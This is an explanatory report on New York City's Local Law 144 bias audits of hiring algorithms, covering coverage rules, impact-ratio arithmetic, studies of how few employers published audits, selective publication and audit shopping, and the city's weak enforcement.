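# Published bias audits of hiring algorithms and the question of audit shopping

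## What did New York City require employers to audit and publish?

New York City's Local Law 144 (LL 144) covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if, within the past year, an independent auditor has compared how it treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the detailed rules, began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. LL 144 was the first law in any jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded in the first months.

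Researchers then looked for the audits and found few, with mostly favourable numbers. This could be good news about hiring software, or employers with unfavourable numbers could have found ways to avoid making them public. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked within the new system and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Whether employers gamed the law is a narrower question, and the answer depends on exactly what the law requires and which choices it leaves to them.

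### Which software the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as software, built on machine learning, statistics or similar techniques, that produces a score, label or recommendation about a person and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The definition excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters. DCWP's rules add that a computer must have determined at least some of the inputs and their relative importance, which also excludes a scoring sheet whose weights a recruiter set by hand.

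The law applies throughout the hiring process, so it covers a program that screens résumés to decide who gets an interview. It does not cover a program that searches a résumé bank and invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The job must also be based at an office in the city, at least part time, or be fully remote but attached to an office there. Employment agencies located in the city are covered as well.

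Most of the doubt about scope comes from the words "substantially assist". DCWP's rules give them a three-part test. A tool meets it if the employer does any one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- considers the output alongside other criteria, but gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- lets the output overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

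Whether a firm needs an audit depends on how it uses the score, so two firms that lease the same résumé-scoring program can have different obligations. If the first ranks applicants by a formula that gives the program's score 50 percent of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the application 30 percent and years of experience 20 percent, it needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the second gives the score 30 percent and the recruiter's reading 50 percent, and never lets the score override the recruiter, it does not need one. Under the rule's wording, a firm that gave the score and two other criteria equal weight would not need an audit either, because the score would not outweigh the others.

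Wright and colleagues point out that this definition mixes technical and organisational criteria. A tool's legal status depends on how an employer describes its own internal process, so a job seeker could meet the same vendor's product at two companies and have the protection of an audit at only one. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the tool, and many recruiters presumably do not use explicit percentages, so there may be no weights to see. The employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) recount in *Auditing the Audits* that industry lobbying helped shape the definition while the city was drafting it.

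### Who carries out the audit, and on what data

The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must have it audited. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty, but it may hire an auditor and give the results to its customers. Several employers can rely on one audit of a shared tool if each has given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before.

The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment". They disqualify anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The rules do not stop the employer or vendor from choosing and paying the auditor, or from talking to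 several auditors first.

An auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use other test data but must explain where the data came from. DCWP has chosen not to define "statistically significant". An employer may also restrict the records to one region or period, but the audit should explain why. Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex from other information. They leave people whose race or sex is unknown out of the calculation, and the summary must include the number of people left out.

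### The arithmetic

The law has one formula for tools that pick people or sort them into classes, and another for tools that only score them. For the first kind, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward or places in a given class. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

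impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick and colleagues give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8 |

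The top group's ratio is always 1.0, by definition. People look at the lowest ratio and usually compare it with 0.8. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under that rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the top group's rate is a general sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice works against a group, whether or not anyone intended it. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78, which would have counted as a warning but not as proof of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called the test "merely a rule of thumb".

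A tool that only scores people may not select anyone, so the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the formula. If 55 of the hundred men and 45 of the hundred women scored above the median, the women's impact ratio would be 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82, regardless of the score the employer required for an interview.

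The auditor does all this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined results can differ a good deal from the separate ones. In an invented example in DCWP's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian applicants as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.65. The ratio is 0.78 for Asian men and 0.33 for Asian women.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the summary must include a justification for the omission, the size of the group, and its selection or scoring rate. In another of DCWP's examples, which covers 2,571 applicants, the only impact ratio below 0.8 is that of Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Because those 17 women are well under 2 percent of the applicants, an auditor could lawfully leave out their ratio, though a reader could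 still calculate it from the published selection rates.

### What employers must post, and what a breach costs

Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the latest audit, a summary of its results and the date the employer began using the tool. This information must appear in the employment section of the employer's website or behind a clearly labelled link there. The summary must describe the source of the data and give the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios for each category, except any ratios omitted under the 2 percent rule. The employer does not have to publish the full audit report. It must keep the summary up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

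Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an AEDT on them. The notice must say that an AEDT will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it will consider, and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. However, LL 144 does not require the employer to offer an alternative. Employers may put the notice on their website or in the job posting, or send it by post or email, in which case only the applicant sees it.

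The civil penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid, published audit is a separate violation, and a missing notice is also a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days), though they note that it is unclear from the text whether violations also multiply by tool, applicant or job posting.

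Few employers have had reason to fear those sums. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that DCWP had not set up an effective enforcement system, as the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) summarise in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. Enforcement may now be getting stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a better-funded DCWP under a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. The audit rules seem likely to stay the same for now, because DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to the end of June 2027, contains no plan to amend them.

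### What the law leaves out

LL 144 does not set a pass mark or require employers to repair or withdraw a tool that gets a bad result. An employer could post the "culture fit" table, with its ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The City of New York tells employers in its guidance that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, but that federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

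Publishing the audits was meant to help job seekers avoid employers with biased tools and to lead employers to press vendors for better ones. But DCWP set up no central repository, so anyone who wants to compare audits has to search the careers pages of individual companies. The law also places no duty on vendors, even though most employers lease their tools from them. A vendor may know how its product performs across hundreds of customers, but it doesn't have to publish that information. Wright and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the limits of city government, which can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere.

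These omissions give employers an incentive not to publish their audits. Because other laws still apply, the EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence in a case that might cost the employer far more than DCWP's fines. Wright and colleagues suggest that some legal advisers may see breaking the posting rule as the smaller risk.

### Two ways of finding nothing

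Someone who studies this law from outside can come away with nothing in two quite different senses.

In the first case, the employer's website has no audit. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this. The term does not accuse the employer of a breach, because a researcher cannot tell whether the law applied. The employer might not use an AEDT, might give its score too little weight for the law to apply, or might have an audit it has not published.

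In the second case, the published audit shows no impact ratio below 0.8. This null finding may mean that the tool treats the groups much alike, that the data or formula could not have shown a disparity that exists, or that employers whose tools did badly never posted their results.

That last possibility connects the two, because an employer that suppresses an audit removes an unfavorable result from the public record. Suppose, for illustration, that ten employers commission audits and five of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If four of those five stay private, the public sees six audits, five of which are clean. The visible share of clean audits is then 83 percent, while the true share is 50 percent, even though no auditor has done anything wrong. The public cannot distinguish the four employers that withheld their audits from employers that never used such a tool.

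### Four choices open to an employer

The rules leave an employer with four decisions that can affect what the public sees. The first is whether the law applies. An employer can decide this by changing how much weight its recruiters give the score, or by interpreting the law's test for coverage in its own favor.

The second is who does the audit. Audit shopping here means looking for an auditor likely to give a favourable result. The same practice is called opinion shopping in accounting and ratings shopping in the credit rating business. An employer that picks an auditor because it is cheap or quick is not audit shopping in this sense, even if the auditor turns out to be lenient.

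The third choice is what to measure, which covers the period, the pool of employers, the use of test data and the treatment of small groups. Gerchick and colleagues mention the term "discrimination-hacking" for when an auditor abuses this freedom by picking the data or the model that makes the figures look best. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result looks significant.

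The fourth choice is whether to publish the audit. In selective publication, a client commissions an audit and publishes it only if the result is acceptable. This works even with an honest, demanding auditor, as long as the client can withhold the report.

People often use "audit shopping" loosely for all four, but a remedy for one may not address another. A list of approved auditors would not get a withheld report published, and a public register of audits would not affect an employer that had decided the law did not apply to it. The four also differ legally. An employer that keeps using an AEDT while withholding the audit is breaking the law, but one that commissions an audit before adopting a tool, dislikes the result and never uses the tool has broken no rule by keeping the report private.

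The law requires employers to publish a summary of the "most recent" audit, but not of earlier ones. It therefore allows an employer unhappy with one auditor's figures to pay a second auditor and post only the later result, though this isn't evidence that any employer has done so.

### Why the evidence comes from New York

Almost all of the evidence about these choices comes from New York City because other places have not required employers to publish audits. In November 2024, NYSSCPA's *States Creating Laws to Counter AI Bias in Hiring* (2024), an accountancy body's digest of reporting by Bloomberg Law, described the city as the only US jurisdiction that required companies to post bias audits. Since then, states have mostly moved towards requiring employers to tell applicants that AI is in use, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates*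 (2026) reported in May. Colorado narrowed its law on algorithmic bias to one that requires notice. Connecticut's law, whose hiring provisions start in October 2027, also requires notice and no audit, although Cunningham and Witt add that courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Since January 2026, Illinois has required notice and prohibited uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. California comes closest to requiring audits. Its privacy agency requires businesses to carry out risk assessments before they use AI in hiring, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year*. The Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois laws will not give researchers a second set of published impact ratios to compare with New York's.

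## How many employers published an audit, and what does a missing one mean?

In the autumn of 2023, about four months after enforcement of LL 144 began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires. According to *Null Compliance*, they found 18 audit reports (5 percent) and 13 notices (3 percent).

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so we can't conclude that the 95 percent for which no audit was found ignored it. The figures do show that even a determined job seeker could find few audits.

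### How the students searched

The students came from a large lecture course in communication and information science and took part for extra credit. After an hour of training, they searched employers' websites and their profiles on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. They spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, which the researchers considered a reasonable limit for a dedicated applicant. The searches ran in two rounds from October 24 to November 9, 2023. In the first round, each student checked one employer, and two students covered each employer. In the second, each student checked three more employers, with less overlap between students.

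The researchers asked the students to save anything that might be relevant, then checked the documents and removed those saved by mistake. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. Large employers also post privacy notices, diversity reports, financial audits and reports on pay bias, and even trained students had trouble telling these apart from what LL 144 requires.

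The advocacy group Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, emailed employers twice to find out what the students had missed. It found two more audits through the replies.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The first row is more relevant because an employer with no openings in the city may have had no current reason to post anything. The choice of row makes little difference to the audit rate.

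Only 11 employers had posted both documents, so the totals imply that seven had an audit but no visible notice and two had a notice but no visible audit. A missing notice means little, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices sent only to applicants. The two missing audits are harder to explain. Those employers had told candidates they used an AEDT, so they had apparently accepted that the law, including its audit requirement, applied to them. Still, the audits may have been on pages the students did not reach.

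### Which employers were in the sample

The researchers started with 568 employers that had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022. Each had hired either a communication or information science major or at least two graduates from any field. They then added the companies in a ranking of the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search that summer. Removing businesses far from New York or with no presence in the United States left 511. The researchers drew 391 of those at random.

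The 5 percent figure is pushed upward because the list included employers already known to have posted audits. The pilot search had found 14 of them. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 (14 × 391 ÷ 511 = 10.7), more than half of the 18 audits in the final count. Removing those 11 leaves seven audits among 380 employers, or just under 2 percent. This is a rough lower figure and not a proper correction, because some of the 14 had probably hired Cornell graduates or offered well-known internships and would have been on the list anyway.

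The sample's other main limit is that Cornell graduates mostly go into professional jobs that require credentials, which could make the figure too high or too low. Wright and colleagues caution that employers in other parts of the job market may differ both in their use of AEDTs and in their openness about them. A retailer or warehouse operator that receives thousands of applications for hourly jobs plausibly has more reason to automate its screening than a consulting firm does. A sample of such employers might contain more tools that need audits, but we can't tell whether it would contain more audits.

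### Other counts

Others who looked for audits in the same period also found few. Fleischer-Black, writing *NYC AI Audit Law* for the Cybersecurity Law Report, had found five companies' results by mid-September 2023, with tips from lawyers and auditors. The pilot search for the Cornell study had already found 19 audits by early August, 14 from employers and five from software vendors that the law does not cover. The later search found fewer, which suggests that these counts depend partly on how hard people looked and where.

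Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they knew to be public between July 2023 and early November 2024. They describe extensive difficulty finding and archiving the documents and extracting the numbers from them.

The gap between 18 and 116 does not mean that compliance rose sixfold, because the larger count covers sixteen months instead of two and a half weeks and did not start from a fixed list of employers. It also counts audits rather than employers, so an employer that audited two tools twice each could account for four. Even in the Cornell study, the 18 employers had posted only 13 different reports, because some had posted the same report as their vendor. Dividing 116 by the number of employers in New York would therefore not give a meaningful publication rate.

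Wright and colleagues found their rates surprisingly low, since surveys describe AI as widespread in recruitment and growing fast. But they also say that no reliable source exists for the share of employers that use AEDTs, so it is unclear how many audits there should have been. The surveys cover AI in hiring and personnel work generally. Vendors sell many services, such as scheduling interviews, that do not help decide who advances, so a company could use a good deal of AI in hiring and still not need an audit.

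### Seven reasons for a missing audit

*Null Compliance* lists seven situations in which a researcher would find no audit on an employer's website. They differ in what they imply about the employer's legal position.

| Why the search finds nothing | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use an AEDT. | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law. | Yes, if the law covers the way it uses the tool |
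| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool. | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one. | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and keeps it private to limit its legal risk. | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It has an audit and notifies candidates by email or post. | Not over the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
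| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find. | Possibly, depending on where they are |

Notifying candidates by email or post explains a missing notice, but doesn't by itself explain a missing audit. Six possible reasons for a missing audit remain, and the study has some evidence on several of them.

Much of the evidence about missing audits comes from employers' replies to Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The other three said it applied in some way, and two of them supplied an audit. One company said it used AEDTs elsewhere but complied with the law by not using them for jobs in New York City. If other employers did the same, some audits are missing because the law led employers to stop using the software, though nobody knows whether applicants were better off with whatever replaced it.

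These replies are weak evidence about the employers that did not answer, because a company that suspects it is breaking the law has more reason to ignore a consumer group's email than one that is confident the law does not cover it. Nobody checked the replies, either. "The law does not apply to us" could mean that the company has no such software, or that it has some but believes a recruiter's opinion counts for more.

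Some employers seem to have misunderstood the law. The students found several statements in which a company told applicants that it did not use AEDTs or did not rely solely on them. Not relying solely on a tool is not enough to exempt an employer, but one that read only the first part of the definition could mistakenly believe it was exempt.

Poor placement must also explain some of the missing audits, because the students missed two that employers later supplied. Students clicked through an average of 19 pages per search. The employers that had posted something put it in a website footer, a list of frequently asked questions, a drop-down menu or a downloadable PDF. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues in interviews that they had clients who completed audits and kept them private.

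The study has no direct evidence on how many employers had not heard of the law or were still waiting for an auditor. Waiting for an auditor was a believable excuse in late 2023, when algorithm auditing was a new industry, but it would be much less convincing three years later.

The list omits the possibility that an employer knows the law covers its tool and never commissions an audit. Wright and colleagues discuss this elsewhere in the paper as "deliberate ignorance", which means avoiding knowledge that could create legal trouble. An employer without an audit has no damaging document to hand over in a lawsuit and can truthfully say that it did not know its figures. This differs from selective publication because there is no unfavourable result to uncover.

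There may also be errors in the other direction, because some employers may post audits that the law does not require. A cautious legal department may prefer to comply when the scope of a new law is unclear, a company may want to look better than its competitors, and auditors have an interest in selling their services to firms that do not need them. One employer in the study posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it stated that its tool was not an AEDT. If the employer was right, its audit counts toward the 18 even though it had no duty to publish it.

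### Why there is no non-compliance rate

A compliance rate is a fraction:

compliance rate = covered employers that published an audit ÷ all covered employers

The Cornell search gives an estimate of how many employers published an audit, but almost no information about how many the law covers, because each employer decides privately whether it is covered. The table below shows how the compliance rate changes with the number of covered employers, using invented numbers for illustration. It assumes that the law covered all 18 employers with audits, that the students missed no audits, and that every other covered employer was in breach.

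| Employers covered by the law (assumed) | Employers with an audit | Compliance rate | Share of the other 373 employers in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 100% | 0% |
| 39 (a tenth of the sample) | 18 | 46% | 6% |
| 196 (half of the sample) | 18 | 9% | 48% |
| 391 (all of the sample) | 18 | 5% | 100% |

The last column shows how likely it is that a company is breaking the law when a job seeker looks for its audit and does not find one. The chance is about 6 percent if the law covered 39 of the employers and nearly half if it covered 196. The search results fit both cases equally well, so the job seeker cannot tell from the missing audit alone which is correct.

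The employers' replies offer one way to guess how many of them the law covered. Three of the 26 respondents, or 12 percent, said that it applied to them. If the same share held across the sample, the law would have covered about 45 of the 391 employers, and 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of 40 percent. That would be far better than the 5 percent for the whole sample, though still poor for a legal requirement. But this estimate relies on companies' unchecked statements about their own duties and assumes that the employers that didn't reply resembled those that did, so it is better treated as a guess favorable to employers than as a finding.

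The number of audits is uncertain as well. If the law covered 39 employers but three of the 18 audits came from companies outside its scope, the compliance rate would be 15 out of 39, or 38 percent, instead of 46 percent. Any audits that the students missed would raise the rate.

Repeating the search would not solve the problem. If a later team found 36 audits among the same 391 employers, the share of covered employers that complied might have doubled, or the number of employers using tools that need an audit might have doubled. A fall would be just as ambiguous, since employers can leave the law's scope by dropping a tool or giving its score less weight. Wright and colleagues conclude that outsiders can count cases of compliance but cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance, for the city or for any group of employers. For the same reason, they say, the published audits cannot support general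 claims about bias in the hiring software used in New York.

Finding the missing number requires the power to question employers, which researchers don't have. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that DCWP lacked it too, because the law relied on complaints and did not authorise the agency to investigate on its own initiative. State auditors later examined DCWP's work and found that the law does allow proactive enforcement, and that the agency had rarely tried it.

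### What the state's auditors found

Those auditors work for the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks how state and local agencies perform. In their December 2025 report, which covers the law's first two years (July 2023 to June 2025), they judged the city's enforcement system ineffective. They interviewed city officials, read DCWP's procedures, tested its complaints system and repeated the agency's review of published audits.

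The complaints system worked badly. New Yorkers can report problems to the city by calling 311, and the state's auditors made test calls about AEDTs. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the auditors' report, staff misrouted 75 percent of the calls, which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city's website also lacked clear instructions for complaining about an AEDT.

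DCWP received very few complaints in those two years and had not looked into why, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The phone line was probably only part of the reason. To complain about a missing audit, applicants would have to suspect that software had scored them and that the score had carried enough weight for the law to apply. A rejected applicant can rarely know either, so even a perfect phone line would not bring in many complaints under a law whose scope depends on an employer's internal process.

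The state's auditors also examined 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed and found at least 17 possible violations, where DCWP had found one problem. According to Timko and Schmidt, the possible violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had a formal workbook for such investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but DLA Piper reports that DCWP used neither when it decided whether companies might have broken the law.

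The difference between one and 17 is strong evidence that the city's review was superficial, but weaker evidence about the employers. The 17 are possible violations, which the agency that enforces the law has not confirmed. One company could account for several of them, so the figures do not mean that about half of the 32 companies were in breach.

The choice of companies also limits what the review shows about missing audits. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that had been keeping a public list of audits. All 32 were included because they had published something. The review therefore tested whether these employers had met the detailed requirements, and did not cover the much larger group with nothing on their websites. This gives employers an awkward incentive to post nothing rather than an imperfect audit, since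 posting one could lead to a government review and a company that posted nothing would probably have escaped this one.

### What the city promised to change

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because if three out of four test calls are misrouted and the agency does not search for violations itself, it would have little evidence whether or not employers were obeying the law. The agency was in much the same position as the Cornell students, except that it had legal powers it could have used to find out more.

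The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, training for staff, and a system to track each complaint from start to finish. It also said it would consult the city's technical experts, track whether employers renewed their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations more. These steps should help it better judge the audits employers post and the complaints it receives.

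But DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding possible violations without them. It also declined to investigate fully the possible violations that the state's auditors had identified, though it said it might look at some of them. The first two refusals matter most for missing audits, because an employer that wrongly decides the law does not cover it will not appear in a review of published audits, and applicants are unlikely to report it. Better handling of complaints will do little to find such employers unless DCWP also looks for them itself.

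### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP became much more active after Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that in the first months DCWP settled with food delivery platforms over minimum pay for more than $5 million and sued another delivery company, Motoclick, over alleged wage theft. DCWP also won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution against an employment agency that had charged job seekers prohibited fees, and took two other employment agencies to court.

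None of those cases involved LL 144, even though the law applies to employment agencies as well as employers and the Cornell study found no audits from any agency. In June, Nelson Mullins still described enforcement as quiet, but warned clients not to take that as a sign of low risk. Law firms and consultants have a commercial interest in such warnings because they sell help with compliance, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, offers LL 144 audits.

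Reports in the autumn suggested that this could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine had set out an AI strategy for the city that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and noted that DCWP had a new Research and Analytics Division to support complex investigations that rely on data. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. If DCWP used them to ask a sample of employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores, it could estimate how many employers the law covers, which the Cornell study could not do.

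No news report up to November 2026 appears to mention a fine under LL 144. Some enforcement may not have been public, because DCWP's first contact with a company can be a request for information or a letter telling it to stop a practice. The state's auditors found a few enforcement actions in the law's first two years, but DCWP had recorded them in little detail and had not checked whether the employers fixed the problems.

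## What did the published audits report?

The audits that researchers found can look very good or rather bad, depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which the four-fifths rule suggests adverse impact. But Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of audits contained at least one such ratio. Both counts can be right because a single audit may contain twenty or more ratios.

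### Nine low ratios out of 386

Wright and colleagues took the 386 impact ratios from the 13 different reports in the Cornell study, about 30 per report. One full set of results has up to 23 ratios (two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and fourteen combinations of the two), and some reports had several sets because the auditor tested a tool against more than one performance goal.

Nine of the 386 ratios, or 2.3 percent, were below 0.8, which leaves 97.7 percent above it. However, the paper's next paragraph gives the share of "published audit reports" with ratios above 0.8 as 96 percent, which matches neither a count of reports nor a count of ratios. With 13 reports, a single report with a low ratio would bring the share down to 92 percent. If the 96 percent refers to ratios, there should be 15 or 16 low ones, not nine. Auditors left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were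 too small, but even if the 386 include these omitted ratios, nine low ratios among the remaining 309 would leave 97 percent above 0.8.

The preprint of *Null Compliance* has the same two figures, so the mismatch predates the published version. Gerchick and colleagues later repeated the 96 percent as a share of ratios. Nine out of 386 is more specific and better to use. Low ratios were rare in these reports by either figure.

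### How Gerchick and colleagues built their dataset

Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding audits and copying out the results. Starting in July 2023, they searched employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, and auditors' websites. They also ran keyword searches and compared their list with those of other researchers. An auditor's website that had one audit often had several more. The resulting sample is not random, because auditors that display their work are easier to find.

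Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which removed the old one from public view. The researchers saved permanent copies, but they had to exclude one report that disappeared before they had preserved it properly.

The results came as PDFs, slides and web pages, so the team used software to extract some tables and typed in others by hand. They checked every entry against the original. Some audits had errors, such as a selection rate that did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The researchers recorded the figures as published, so their findings describe what the audits reported, which may differ from what the tools did.

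The team released the full dataset and its code, so anyone can recount the results differently. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) updated its public list of audits with links to the saved copies. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits*, a directory entry last updated in March 2026, describes the list as active.

In the dataset, a report is the document that an organisation posts, and it can contain several audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The 44 reports contain 116 audits. They come from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors, and cover tools from 22 vendors. Eleven auditors carried out the audits, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports.

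### Where the low ratios were

Gerchick and colleagues also counted breakdowns. A breakdown is one table within an audit, such as the results by sex or by race. They found a ratio below 0.8 in 23 percent of breakdowns, all of them by race or by race and sex combined.

The 23 percent and 53 percent figures are consistent with each other. If every audit has three breakdowns, 23 percent of breakdowns is about 0.7 per audit with a low ratio. Spread over 53 percent of the audits, that is an average of 1.3 per affected audit, so an affected audit typically had a low ratio in one of its tables and sometimes in two.

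None of the 116 audits reported a ratio below 0.8 by sex, partly because a breakdown by sex has only two groups, so only one ratio can be low. Still, if that ratio had a 3 percent chance of being below 0.8, one would expect three or four cases. Finding none is evidence that these tools treated men and women more alike than they treated racial groups, but the evidence is modest because many of the audits cover the same tools.

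In 41 percent of the breakdowns by race with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. In the other 59 percent, the researchers saw fewer clear trends, and both the group with the low rate and the comparison group varied.

### Why the unit of counting matters

The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) posted the results of an audit completed in May 2026. The audit used data on applications from June 2025 to April 2026 and reported 16 impact ratios in three breakdowns.

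| Breakdown | Number of ratios | Lowest ratio | Group with the lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 0.97 | Women |
| Race or ethnicity | 5 | 0.81 | Asian applicants |
| Sex and race combined | 9 | 0.81 | Asian women, just below Asian men |

None of the ratios is below 0.8, so this audit counts as a null finding. If about 120 fewer of the 17,531 Asian women had passed, their ratio would have dropped just below 0.8. How large that small change looks would depend on the unit counted, because one in 16 ratios (6 percent) would be low, while one in three breakdowns and 100 percent of audits would include a low ratio.

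The PwC audit also shows that a null finding is possible even when pass rates differ greatly between groups. About 86 percent of the more than 24,000 white applicants passed, compared with 70 percent of the more than 41,000 Asian applicants. Chance cannot explain a gap that large among so many applicants, though there may be a lawful, job-related reason for it.

The percentage of audits with at least one ratio below 0.8 is higher than the percentage of individual ratios below 0.8, and the difference grows with the number of ratios in each audit. If each ratio independently had a 3 percent chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of including at least one.

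| Ratios in the audit | Chance of at least one below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 30 | 60% |

By the same calculation, if 2.3 percent of the ratios in the Cornell study are low and each report has about 30 ratios, about half of the reports should have at least one low ratio. That is close to the 53 percent that Gerchick and colleagues found for audits, although the two studies seem to disagree.

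This does not prove that the studies agree, because real ratios are not independent. Low ratios tend to cluster, as in the PwC audit, where the three lowest all concern Asian applicants, so fewer audits contain one. The nine low ratios in the Cornell study could have come from nine reports or from one, and Wright and colleagues do not give the number. Many audits also have fewer than 30 ratios. With 16 ratios, as in the PwC audit, a 2.3 percent rate would produce at least one low ratio in only about 31 percent of audits. The unit of counting explains much of the gap between the studies, but perhaps not all of it.

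### What else differs between the two studies

The studies also looked at different audits.

| | Wright and colleagues | Gerchick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October and November 2023 | July 2023 to early November 2024 |
| Where they looked | A list of 391 employers | Any employer, vendor or auditor they could find |
| What they counted | 386 ratios in 13 different reports | 116 audits in 44 reports |
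| Results below 0.8 | 2.3% of ratios | At least one ratio in 53% of audits and 23% of breakdowns |

The longer period included second audits of some tools. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, 13 had a counterpart for 2024. For the other 12, the employer or vendor may have broken the rule on yearly audits, stopped using or selling the tool, or posted an audit that the researchers missed. A tool audited in both years counts twice in the larger study, and so does any low ratio that appears in both audits.

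The larger study also gives a lot of weight to a few employers. It found ratios above 1.0 in 54 percent of audits, which should be impossible if the auditor compares every group with the highest-rated one. Most of these were DCI's audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments, used by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer or Burlington. These four employers must account for more than a quarter of the 116 audits. Their share may be closer to half, because the researchers describe only one other audit with ratios above 1.0. If HireVue's tools did better or worse than others, the 53 percent would largely reflect that.

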